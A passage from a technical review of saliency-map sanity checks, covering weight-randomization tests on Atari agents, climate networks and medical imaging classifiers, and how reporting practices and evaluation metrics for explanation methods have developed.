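The evidence is limited to 15 COCO images, and the researchers judged most of the maps by eye. They treat the extra point as the sign of a pass, but it requires only one positive criterion, which can be just a change in the range of the scores. The paper also contradicts itself. According to its results, all the methods pass the weight test, but according to its conclusion, only EfficientDet-D0 produces explanations that pass both tests.

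### Game-playing agents

*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) tested agents that had learned to play four Atari games. Each agent receives the last four frames and estimates the reward it can expect after each possible action. These estimates, called q-values, take the place of the logits. The layers are still convolutional and the features are still pixels, so only the task and the kind of saliency method are new.

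Huber and colleagues tested five methods that alter parts of the frame and measure how the q-values respond, without a backward pass. They ran the cascading randomization from the output layer down on 1,000 states from each game. They compared maps by Spearman correlation, SSIM and HOG, and counted a map with all its signs reversed as unchanged. Most methods depended on the weights about as much as the best gradient methods had in earlier studies.

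The exception was Noise Sensitivity, which blurs a small circle of the frame and scores it by the change in all the q-values together:

$$\tfrac12\,\|q(I)-q(I')\|^2$$

where $I$ is the original frame and $I'$ the blurred one. Its maps changed little when the output layer became random. Huber and colleagues then tried two modifications. Covering the circle in black instead of blurring it made hardly any difference. Scoring only the drop in the q-value of the chosen action made the maps depend far more on the learned weights.

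A short calculation suggests why. Let $\Delta h$ be the change in the last hidden layer when the circle is blurred, and let the output layer have independent random weights with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. With $n$ actions, the expected score is

$$\tfrac12\,n\,c^2\,\|\Delta h\|^2$$

The pattern in this map depends only on the hidden layer. If blurring a ghost in Pac-Man changes that layer ten times as much as blurring a wall, the ghost scores about a hundred times as high on average across random draws of the output weights. Squaring removes the signs that distinguish one action from another. Guided backpropagation has the same kind of loss, but this method uses only the network's inputs and outputs.

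LIME did well by Spearman correlation and SSIM, but its HOG score stayed very high. The fixed borders between its segments probably explain this, as in *Playing the network backward*, so the high score is not evidence that LIME ignores the weights.

It is also unclear which output a map should explain when an agent uses q-values, because each q-value combines the value of the situation with the value of the action. Adding the same amount to every q-value does not change the agent's choice. Huber and colleagues therefore also measured how far the chosen action's q-value exceeds the average, and found that different methods were best for this difference and for the q-value itself. In Pac-Man, most methods often highlighted the score display, which indicates how well the game is going. SARFA, a method designed to isolate the choice of action, did not highlight it in any map they inspected.

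### Climate maps

In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) studied two networks that predict the decade from a global map of a year's average temperatures. The maps came from climate simulations covering 1920 to 2080. One network was a multilayer perceptron with no convolutions, and the other had a single convolutional layer.

They altered the weights one layer at a time and averaged the rank correlations with the original map. To make different tests comparable, they converted each result into a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 matches the performance of a random map built to do badly. On the perceptron, scores for weight randomization ranged from 0.58 to 0.99. The gradient, SmoothGrad and two related methods did better than integrated gradients, gradient times input and LRP. The worst was LRP with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, the positive-only rule that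 loses information about the output layer on image networks. The first four methods also did better on the convolutional network.

When Bommer and colleagues tested faithfulness by altering parts of the temperature map, the ranking reversed, and methods that multiply by the input did best. Part of their advantage arises because they estimate each place's contribution, while the gradient estimates only the effect of a small change. Multiplying by the input has a drawback here too. The researchers standardized each place's temperature against its own average, so a place at its average temperature scores zero even if the network is sensitive to it.

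Comparing the maps for different classes worked less well, with skill scores between 0.1 and 0.58. Neighbouring decades have similar temperature patterns, and a network can correctly use the same region for both. Bommer and colleagues therefore recommend this test only when the classes are clearly distinct. Their averages come from 50 samples. Noise may also have improved the gradient methods' results in the weight test, as it can on photographs.

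### Which findings recur?

The loss of signs recurs most widely. It appears in text classifiers when researchers take the norm of a token's scores, in Atari agents when Noise Sensitivity squares the changes in the q-values, and in climate networks when LRP keeps only positive contributions. The climate result matters most for the theory because it comes from a perceptron, which has no convolutions. It fits the rank-1 argument by Sixt and colleagues, which requires only non-negative matrices that mix their inputs.

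Multiplying by the input also has similar effects on photographs and temperature maps, but it matters less for text once one adds up the entries of each embedding. Similarity scores can be misleading for several reasons, including the checkerboard patterns of Faster R-CNN and the segment borders of LIME. Randomization and removal tests also conflict in more than one setting. Bommer and colleagues found this conflict on climate maps, and the choice between norm and signed sum produces it on text.

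The edge drawings, by contrast, seem specific to convolutional networks that process images. The explanation for them relies on small filters that slide across a picture, and a sentence has no outlines to trace. The failure of guided backpropagation is narrower still because it requires ReLUs. On the one detector without them, the method became the plain gradient. None of the text or climate studies tested guided backpropagation, so it is unknown whether it would rebuild the input there.

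## Do saliency maps for medical images pass these checks?

The original weight test by Adebayo and colleagues included a medical example, the skeletal X-ray. It came from a Radiological Society of North America competition in which networks estimated children's ages in months from X-rays of the hand. Guided backpropagation produced almost the same map for a trained Inception v4 network as for one with random weights, so the map could not show which bones the trained network relied on. The software error that Sixt and colleagues confirmed may have exaggerated the similarity.

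The map would highlight the growth plates even if the network's age estimates were meaningless, but a radiologist who sees them highlighted may take them as the reason for an estimate. Some studies present maps to be read this way. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) describes a study in which participants saw a map with each result so that they could judge whether the network had used the appropriate area of the X-ray. Explanations can also increase clinicians' trust in a system. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (2024), a systematic review, found a positive association between explanations and perceived trust in four of seven medical imaging studies.

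### Eight methods on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues, including Julius Adebayo, carried out the most detailed study of this question, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. They used 10,675 X-rays from a dataset on pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and 14,863 from one on pneumonia. Specialists had outlined each pneumothorax and drawn boxes around each area of pneumonia.

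For each disease, they fine-tuned two networks, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, to tell whether it was present. The networks ranked a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it 89 to 94 per cent of the time (their AUC). Arun and colleagues then applied four criteria to eight saliency methods:

1. **Localization.** Do high scores fall inside the marked area? They compared the maps with the average of all the marked areas in the training and validation images, and with networks trained to locate the disease, a U-Net for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet for pneumonia.
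2. **Sensitivity to the weights.** They randomized Inception v3 from the output down and measured the SSIM between the old and new maps. A method passed if the SSIM for the completely random network was below the average for 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network.
3. **Repeatability.** Do two separately trained Inception v3 networks give similar maps?
4. **Reproducibility.** Do Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 give similar maps?

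One of the eight methods, XRAI, divides the image into segments and ranks them using integrated gradients. The localization columns in the table give the probability that a pixel inside the marked area scores higher than one outside it. The last two columns give the SSIM after full randomization, followed by the threshold.

| Method | Localization, pneumothorax | Localization, pneumonia | Randomization, pneumothorax | Randomization, pneumonia |
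|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.697 | 0.787 | 0.250 / 0.239, fail | 0.173 / 0.200, pass |
| SmoothGrad | 0.699 | 0.624 | 0.565 / 0.314, fail | 0.253 / 0.315, pass |
| Integrated gradients | 0.669 | 0.787 | 0.306 / 0.239, fail | 0.230 / 0.212, fail |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 0.640 | 0.608 | 0.567 / 0.501, fail | 0.324 / 0.600, pass |
| Grad-CAM | 0.651 | 0.809 | 0.430 / 0.435, pass | 0.369 / 0.542, pass |
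| XRAI | 0.800 | 0.890 | 0.814 / 0.631, fail | 0.723 / 0.646, fail |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.707 | 0.622 | 0.355 / 0.359, pass | 0.234 / 0.299, pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.687 | 0.763 | 0.409 / 0.627, pass | 0.494 / 0.564, pass |
| Average marked area | 0.730 | 0.886 | | |
| U-Net or RetinaNet | 0.874 | 0.947 | | |

Because the marked areas are small, Arun and colleagues based their main localization results on the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives less credit for the many normal pixels. Of the eight saliency methods, XRAI scored highest on both pneumothorax (0.224) and pneumonia (0.519), and smoothed integrated gradients scored lowest (0.024 and 0.160). The average marked area, which uses neither the network nor the patient's X-ray, scored 0.142 and 0.465. Only XRAI did significantly better than this average. The U-Net scored 0.404 on pneumothorax and the RetinaNet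 scored 0.596 on pneumonia, both significantly better than every saliency method.

This comparison helps anyone choosing a tool to find disease, but it is less informative about whether a map explains the classifier. The U-Net and RetinaNet were trained on marked locations, while the classifiers were trained only on whether the disease was present. Arun and colleagues also point out that a classifier may detect a pneumothorax from the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. A correct map would then highlight the tube, much of which can lie outside the marked area.

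Surprisingly, guided backpropagation passed the weight test on both diseases. On pneumothorax it passed by only 0.004. The threshold comes from 50 pairs with a standard deviation of 0.076, so its standard error is about 0.011, and another 50 pairs could easily have reversed the result. The SSIM also stayed above the threshold until the randomization reached the layer nearest the input. This fits the earlier finding that guided maps depend mainly on the early layers, so passing the test does not show that they reflect the later ones.

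XRAI was the most repeatable method, with an SSIM between maps from two trained networks of 0.643 on pneumothorax and 0.836 on pneumonia. SmoothGrad was the least repeatable, at 0.176 and 0.270. Two U-Nets scored 0.976 and two RetinaNets 0.802. XRAI also scored highest between the two architectures, with 0.487 on pneumothorax and 0.754 on pneumonia. The lowest scores there were 0.169 for the gradient on pneumothorax and 0.184 for SmoothGrad on pneumonia.

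A method whose maps did not depend on the network would be perfectly repeatable, so high repeatability is not necessarily a good sign. On pneumothorax, XRAI's maps from a trained and a random network were more alike (0.814) than its maps from two trained networks (0.643). Low repeatability is ambiguous too, because two equally accurate networks can rely on different evidence, and Arun and colleagues accept that the networks' explanations need not match.

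### Skin, eyes and heartbeats

Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) point out in *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* that a map that only traces edges could be especially misleading in skin images, because doctors use the border of a mole to diagnose melanoma. To test Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP, they trained 30 versions of an Inception network to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. The networks had an average AUC of 85 per cent.

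When Young and colleagues randomized layers of one network, the SSIM of the Grad-CAM maps fell by 23 per cent at the first layer and by 2 to 4 per cent at each of four others. For KernelSHAP, it fell by 17 per cent at the first layer and by 3 to 7 per cent at each of the others. They count both methods as passing. However, the maps differed by about 20 per cent on average between three trained networks with the same AUC, so retraining a network changed the maps about as much as randomizing its first layer. Part of KernelSHAP's change may come from its random sampling, since two runs on the same network and image had an average SSIM of only 0.92.

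Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023), in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, studied glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. They trained 20 networks of four architectures on photographs of the back of the eye and tested nine saliency methods. They compared the maps by region rather than by individual pixel, dividing each image into six sectors of the optic disc and the background. They kept only pixels that scored above 75 per cent of the map's maximum and calculated the share of these pixels in each sector.

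Sigut and colleagues kept all nine methods after full weight randomization because the rank correlations between the old and new shares were at most about 0.25 in absolute value. They then retrained the networks after changing half of the training labels. They discarded guided backpropagation and ScoreCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, because the median correlations with the original maps were close to or above 0.50 on ResNet-50 and Xception.

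The low correlations in the weight test are weak evidence that the saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. For VGG-19 and Inception v3, networks trained on different subsets of the data generally had median correlations of only 0 to 0.25 with each other, so a similarly low correlation with a random network does not show much. The sector shares also leave out the fine detail in which guided backpropagation tends to copy the image.

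*Signal or noise?* (2026) applies the test to electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity rather than images. The researchers took a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and randomized it from the output layer down. For every method, the correlation with the original map fell within the first three steps, at the same rate as the network's AUC. The correlation reached nearly zero for most methods, but for the gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation it fell more slowly and did not quite reach zero even when the whole network was random.

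Other recent studies still design the check in different ways. *LAYER* (2025), a study of tissue layers in low back pain, randomized a network and treated a significant drop in the average size of the saliency scores as confirmation that the scores depend on learned weights, although small random weights alone can cause such a drop. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* (2026) describes a more informative design with two reference points. The lower one is the similarity to a map of another image of the same class. The upper one is the agreement between maps from two halves of a set of 25 trained output layers. The study used only 24 images for randomizing the output layer and 12 for the cascade.

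### Aligned anatomy and small lesions

Medical images make the weight test harder to interpret because different patients have the same organs in roughly the same places. Researchers often align brain scans to a common template, which makes them even more similar. Maps from trained and random networks can then look alike because both follow the anatomy. Photographs of single objects cause the same problem to a lesser degree. A map can also appear to agree with medical knowledge by accident.

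In *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia*, Leonardsen, Persson and colleagues (2024) trained networks to distinguish MRI scans of 854 people with dementia from those of 854 matched controls, reaching an AUC of 0.908. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to produce an average map for the correctly classified patients and compared it with a reference map of brain changes from earlier studies. They did the same with a network that predicted sex, a network with random weights, and randomized images. They also progressively covered the highest-scoring regions of each scan and measured the drop in the dementia network's prediction.

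| Source of the map | Correlation with the reference map | Average drop in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia network | 0.64 | 0.231 |
| Sex network | 0.41 | 0.009 |
| Random weights | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| Randomized images | 0.12 | −0.001 |

A network that had learned nothing still produced a map with a correlation of 0.40 with the known pattern of disease, so agreement with the medical literature is weak evidence without a comparison to such a network. This matters for studies such as *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns* (2022), which reports that maps from LRP, integrated gradients and Guided Grad-CAM overlapped with the results of 77 earlier studies.

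Covering parts of the scan separated the maps much more clearly than the correlation did. Only the dementia network's own map identified regions that the dementia network needed. The comparison with the sex network is especially useful because that network had also learned from real brains, but for a different task. None of these controls isolates the influence of the last layers, which some LRP rules lose.

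Small lesions cause the opposite problem, because a medically important change may barely affect a similarity score. Suppose a map has 10,000 pixels, and the 100 pixels covering a lesion have the highest scores. If randomization gives those 100 pixels the lowest scores and keeps the others in the same order, the Spearman correlation between the two maps is still about 0.94, even though the second map no longer highlights the lesion. Comparing the scores inside the lesion separately would reveal the change.

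Methods that multiply by the input can also leave dark structures out of their maps. Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues (2025), in *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis*, used LRP to study how networks estimate age from brain scans. They expected small fluid-filled spaces around blood vessels to have a value of zero in one type of scan, and therefore zero relevance, so they widened these regions by one or two voxels (three-dimensional pixels) to include any relevance at the borders. They also warn that even experts have limited intuition about such maps and may read their expectations into them.

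### Two different failures

A map that does not depend on the weights can still highlight a lesion. On chest X-rays, XRAI located both diseases tested better than any other saliency method but failed the weight test on both. Its maps may help someone find suspicious areas, but they are poor evidence of how the network reached its result.

Other maps depend on the weights but miss the lesion. SmoothGrad passed the weight test on pneumonia, yet its maps located the pneumonia significantly better when the network's weights were random than when they were trained. Grad-CAM, which generally passes weight tests, is a more extreme example. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet for three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed accurately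 to its core.

If a saliency map hardly depends on the network's weights, a different saliency method is needed. If the map depends on them but misses the lesion, the method may be inaccurate or the network may be using another part of the image. Young and colleagues found maps that highlighted the dark corners of skin photographs. In one case, the network had wrongly classified a melanoma as harmless with 99.6 per cent confidence. Covering the corners and running the network again would show whether they had influenced the prediction.

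### What a pass would allow in a clinic

Developers can reasonably use a method that passes the weight test with a network to look for faults in that network. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024), gradient maps highlighted heart monitor wires, tubes and annotations on the X-rays as well as the lungs. Developers can follow up on such a map, for example by removing the annotations and checking whether the prediction changes. A method that passes with one network or disease may not pass with another. With the same architecture, the gradient and SmoothGrad both passed on pneumonia and failed on pneumothorax.

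Passing these checks does not justify using a saliency map to locate disease. Arun and colleagues recommend networks trained to detect or outline disease for that purpose. The map also can't serve as a second opinion on the diagnosis, because a highlighted lesion shows at most that the network used that area. The network may not have recognised the signs a doctor would look for, and its diagnosis may be wrong.

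Young and colleagues suggest a more limited use, in which doctors ignore a prediction if the map clearly highlights something irrelevant. This would require a method that rarely misses the lesion when the network has used it. For the three-dimensional scans, ignoring every prediction whose map highlighted the wrong slices would have meant ignoring 113 of 150, whether or not they were correct.

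## How have the checks changed the way explanation methods are evaluated?

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency methods that were already in use. Since then, researchers who propose a new method have often run the weight randomization test on it and reported the result in the same paper. Some measure how much the maps change, while others show a few heatmaps and declare that the method passes.

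### Pictures or measurements

Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022) ran the test on h-Shap, a method for finding the important parts of an image, in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*. h-Shap splits the image into quadrants and calculates a Shapley value for each, which takes only 16 runs of the network, one for each combination of visible quadrants. It then drops the quadrants that add nothing to the score and repeats the process on the others.

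"Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations" compares h-Shap with five other methods on three tasks: detecting a cross among coloured shapes, malaria parasites in blood smears, and green traffic lights. It applies the randomization test only to the small network used for the first task, replacing all its weights at once. It concludes that all six methods pass because the maps "degrade completely". The evidence is a set of example maps, with no similarity score.

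Teneggi and colleagues could have measured how far each method's maps degraded by calculating an F1 score for the random network. They had already calculated this score, which measures how well the highlighted pixels match the known positions of the crosses, for 600 of the images with crosses. Randomizing every weight at once is also an easy version of the test, since it can't reveal that a method ignores only the later layers.

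In *SUNY*, Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023) proposed a method related to Grad-CAM that gives each grid of the last convolutional layer two weights. One reflects how far the class probability falls when the grid's part of the image is removed, and the other how much of the probability remains when only that part is kept. A second version removes or keeps filters instead of image regions. For the sanity check, they randomized VGG16 from the output layer down and showed both versions' maps for one ImageNet photograph. They concluded that SUNY passes because the maps visibly changed.

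In the rest of the evaluation, Xuan and colleagues compared SUNY with seven other methods on three networks, using every correctly classified image from two validation sets that together contain almost 56,000 images. A similarity score over even a few hundred of these images would have been more convincing than one randomization example. It would have been especially useful for this family of methods, because Khakzar and colleagues had found that some relatives of Grad-CAM barely respond to randomization.

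Jeanneret and colleagues did measure the change in HiT's maps, which kept some correlation with the originals. HiT could hardly have failed completely, because its map is a breakdown of the class score itself. If $u_p$ is the vector that patch $p$ contributes and $w_c$ the output weights for the class, the patch's score is, apart from a bias,

$$M_p = w_c \cdot u_p$$

New output weights therefore change the scores directly, but they don't necessarily remove all similarity between the old and new scores. With random output weights, the average size of a patch's score is proportional to the length of its vector $u_p$, so a patch with a long vector tends to have a large score in absolute value both before and after randomization. This may explain part of the correlation that remained.

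| Paper | Weights randomized | Evidence | Conclusion in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teneggi and colleagues (h-Shap) | All at once | Example maps from the synthetic task | All six methods pass |
| Xuan and colleagues (SUNY) | From the output down | Maps of one photograph | Both versions pass |
| Jeanneret and colleagues (HiT) | From the output down | Two correlation scores and example maps | The maps show what the model sees |

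These three papers show that the test has become a familiar part of such work, but they don't show how common it is or establish a steady move from pictures to measurements. For example, the 2025 paper on dynamic accumulated attention maps still relied on pictures, while *Hidden Monotonicity* reported several similarity scores a year later.

### Surveys and a reporting checklist

Surveys have been slower to cover evaluation in depth. Sarpong and Commey compared their 2026 survey with ten earlier ones and judged that only one, a 2023 review by Nauta and colleagues, covered evaluation and failure modes substantially. None of the ten offered a checklist for reporting saliency results.

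Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist. The eighth item is to report the outcome of at least one of the two randomization tests. If a method is largely insensitive to the weights, its maps alone should not support strong claims about how a particular model reasons. The ninth item is to add at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, for which they recommend the Quantus software library. Other items cover details that can determine the result of a randomization test, including whether the scores keep their signs and which random seeds the researchers used.

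The eighth item is easy to satisfy without giving much information. Sarpong and Commey illustrate the checklist with two short sample reports. The first, on a credit-risk model made of decision trees, states that the cosine similarity to the map "under random weights" was below 0.1. Decision trees have split points and leaf values rather than layers of weights, so a reader would need to know what was randomized. The second, on integrated gradients for a ResNet-50, states only that the method passed under cascading randomization. It omits the most important detail, which is whether the comparison kept the signs, because the result for integrated gradients depends heavily on that choice.

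Their survey also lists published results for each method in a table separate from the one for mathematical axioms. This is sensible because completeness follows from a method's formula, whereas a randomization result also depends on the software, the network and the images. But the table shows most results only as a tick or a cross. Integrated gradients and gradient times input get ticks for both tests, with the 2018 paper as the source, although Adebayo and colleagues found that these maps still showed the object after randomization. Guided backpropagation gets a cross for the label test, although its maps did change visibly.

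The test has also become one requirement among several. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) presents its own test of sensitivity to the weights as necessary for faithfulness. A faithful method must also give similar explanations when the inputs or weights change only slightly.

An explanation method can be both sensitive and stable, because the two requirements concern changes of different sizes. Replacing all the weights of a linear model should change its gradient map greatly, while changing one weight from 4 to 4.01 should barely affect it. The stability requirement also rules out the method that uses the weights to seed a random number generator, because even a tiny change to one weight would produce an entirely different map.

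### Testing the metrics

Researchers soon began to question the scores they use to compare saliency methods, too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined measures of how accurately a map reflects each pixel's relevance to the classifier's output. They found that researchers calculated these measures inconsistently, and that the differences significantly affected the results.

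Tomsett and colleagues assessed the metrics used to rank saliency methods with measures of reliability from psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational tests. A reliable exam should rank students in much the same order whichever suitable questions it contains. Similarly, a reliable metric should rank saliency methods in much the same order from one image to the next. The researchers found that the metrics could be unreliable and inconsistent when applied to individual maps, so rankings based on them could be untrustworthy.

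An average can hide this problem. Suppose a metric gives one method scores of 10, 1, 1 and 1 on four images and gives another method a score of 2 on each. Someone who sees only the averages, 3.25 and 2, would choose the first method, even though the second does better on three of the four images.

The evaluations of SUNY and HiT contain similar warnings. Both use deletion, which is an occlusion test, and insertion, which adds the highest-scoring parts to a blank or blurred image. The score is the area under the class-probability curve, so lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion.

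Jeanneret and colleagues ran the insertion and deletion tests with two kinds of replacement, zeros and a blurred copy of the image. On photographs of pets, HiT's maps beat Grad-CAM on insertion by 0.67 to 0.64 with zeros, but the two tied at 0.60 with blurring. On photographs of cars, the deletion score for HiT's maps was 0.09 with zeros and 0.20 with blurring, but they beat Grad-CAM in both cases. A paper that used only one replacement could therefore report a lead that disappears with the other.

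Rankings can also change with the network. Xuan and colleagues calculated an overall score by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, so higher is better. The table shows their ImageNet results for two of the seven older methods.

| Method | VGG16 | Inception v3 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 0.531 (best of the seven) | 0.522 | 0.390 (worst) |
| RISE | 0.500 | 0.504 (worst) | 0.563 (best) |

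These reversals show that a ranking from a single network is weak evidence of how the methods compare in general. They don't prove that the metric is faulty, because a method may really work better with one network than another. Sarpong and Commey draw a similar lesson from the work of Tomsett and colleagues, and recommend that researchers use several metrics and report any disagreements rather than treat one metric as authoritative.

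Hooker and colleagues designed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain) to try to fix a known weakness of deletion tests, which is that the altered images are unlike the training data. Researchers delete the highest-scoring pixels from all the images and train a new network on what remains. Sarpong and Commey explain that if the scores pick out the pixels the network relies on, accuracy should fall much further than it does after random deletions. The test takes a lot of computation because each fraction of pixels deleted requires another training run.

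Retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose every image contains the same clue on the left and on the right, and the original network uses only the left one. A correct map highlights the left clue, but after ROAR deletes it, the retrained network can learn to use the right one, so accuracy may not fall, in which case the correct map would get a low score.

Another approach is to create a case where the right answer is known. For text classifiers, Bastings and colleagues insert artificial clues into the training data, confirm that the network relies on them, and check whether a saliency method ranks them near the top. Sarpong and Commey consider this important because it shows directly what the network uses, which human judgements about the relevant words cannot do. However, a method that finds an obvious inserted word may still miss subtler evidence.

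Researchers later tested the randomization tests themselves. Hedström and colleagues measured the reliability of the original test and its two repaired versions, and none came close to a perfect score.

### What happened to the methods that failed

Guided backpropagation has become less prominent in comparisons of new methods, but it hasn't disappeared. The evaluations of h-Shap, SUNY and HiT all left it out. These omissions are only weak evidence that the 2018 results discouraged researchers from using it. Xuan and colleagues, for example, compared only methods that give different maps for different classes, which excludes guided backpropagation regardless of how it performs when the weights are randomized.

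Recent surveys differ in how they treat the method. Wang and colleagues still describe it alongside the other gradient methods, but note that it cannot identify negative influences on the output. Sarpong and Commey leave it out of the methods they list as standard for convolutional image networks. They also find that it satisfies none of their nine axioms in general, and only one, continuity, under some conditions. So there is a case against the method that doesn't depend on the randomization tests.

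Applied researchers still use guided backpropagation or close relatives of it. A 2022 study of Alzheimer's disease patterns used Guided Grad-CAM, and a 2023 study of image intensity adapted guided backpropagation to look beyond edges. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues recommended guided backpropagation for finding hidden triggers in image classifiers. Using a map to find a conspicuous trigger is less open to criticism than using one to explain a diagnosis, because it requires less of the map.

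Researchers in at least one applied study used the checks to decide which methods to keep. Sigut and colleagues dropped guided backpropagation and ScoreCAM from their glaucoma study because of the label test. They ruled out these methods for a specific task before interpreting the maps, which is close to what Adebayo and colleagues intended.

Other papers use the test to draw stronger conclusions. Xuan and colleagues present it as a way to establish whether a method is a "reliable explanation" of the model's behaviour, and *Hidden Monotonicity* uses it to rank methods.

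Researchers who test their own method also have a conflict of interest. They choose the network, the layers to randomize, the example images and the similarity score, and have a reason to prefer choices that lead to a pass. *Playing the network backward*, a welcome exception, reports that its own method's maps fail.
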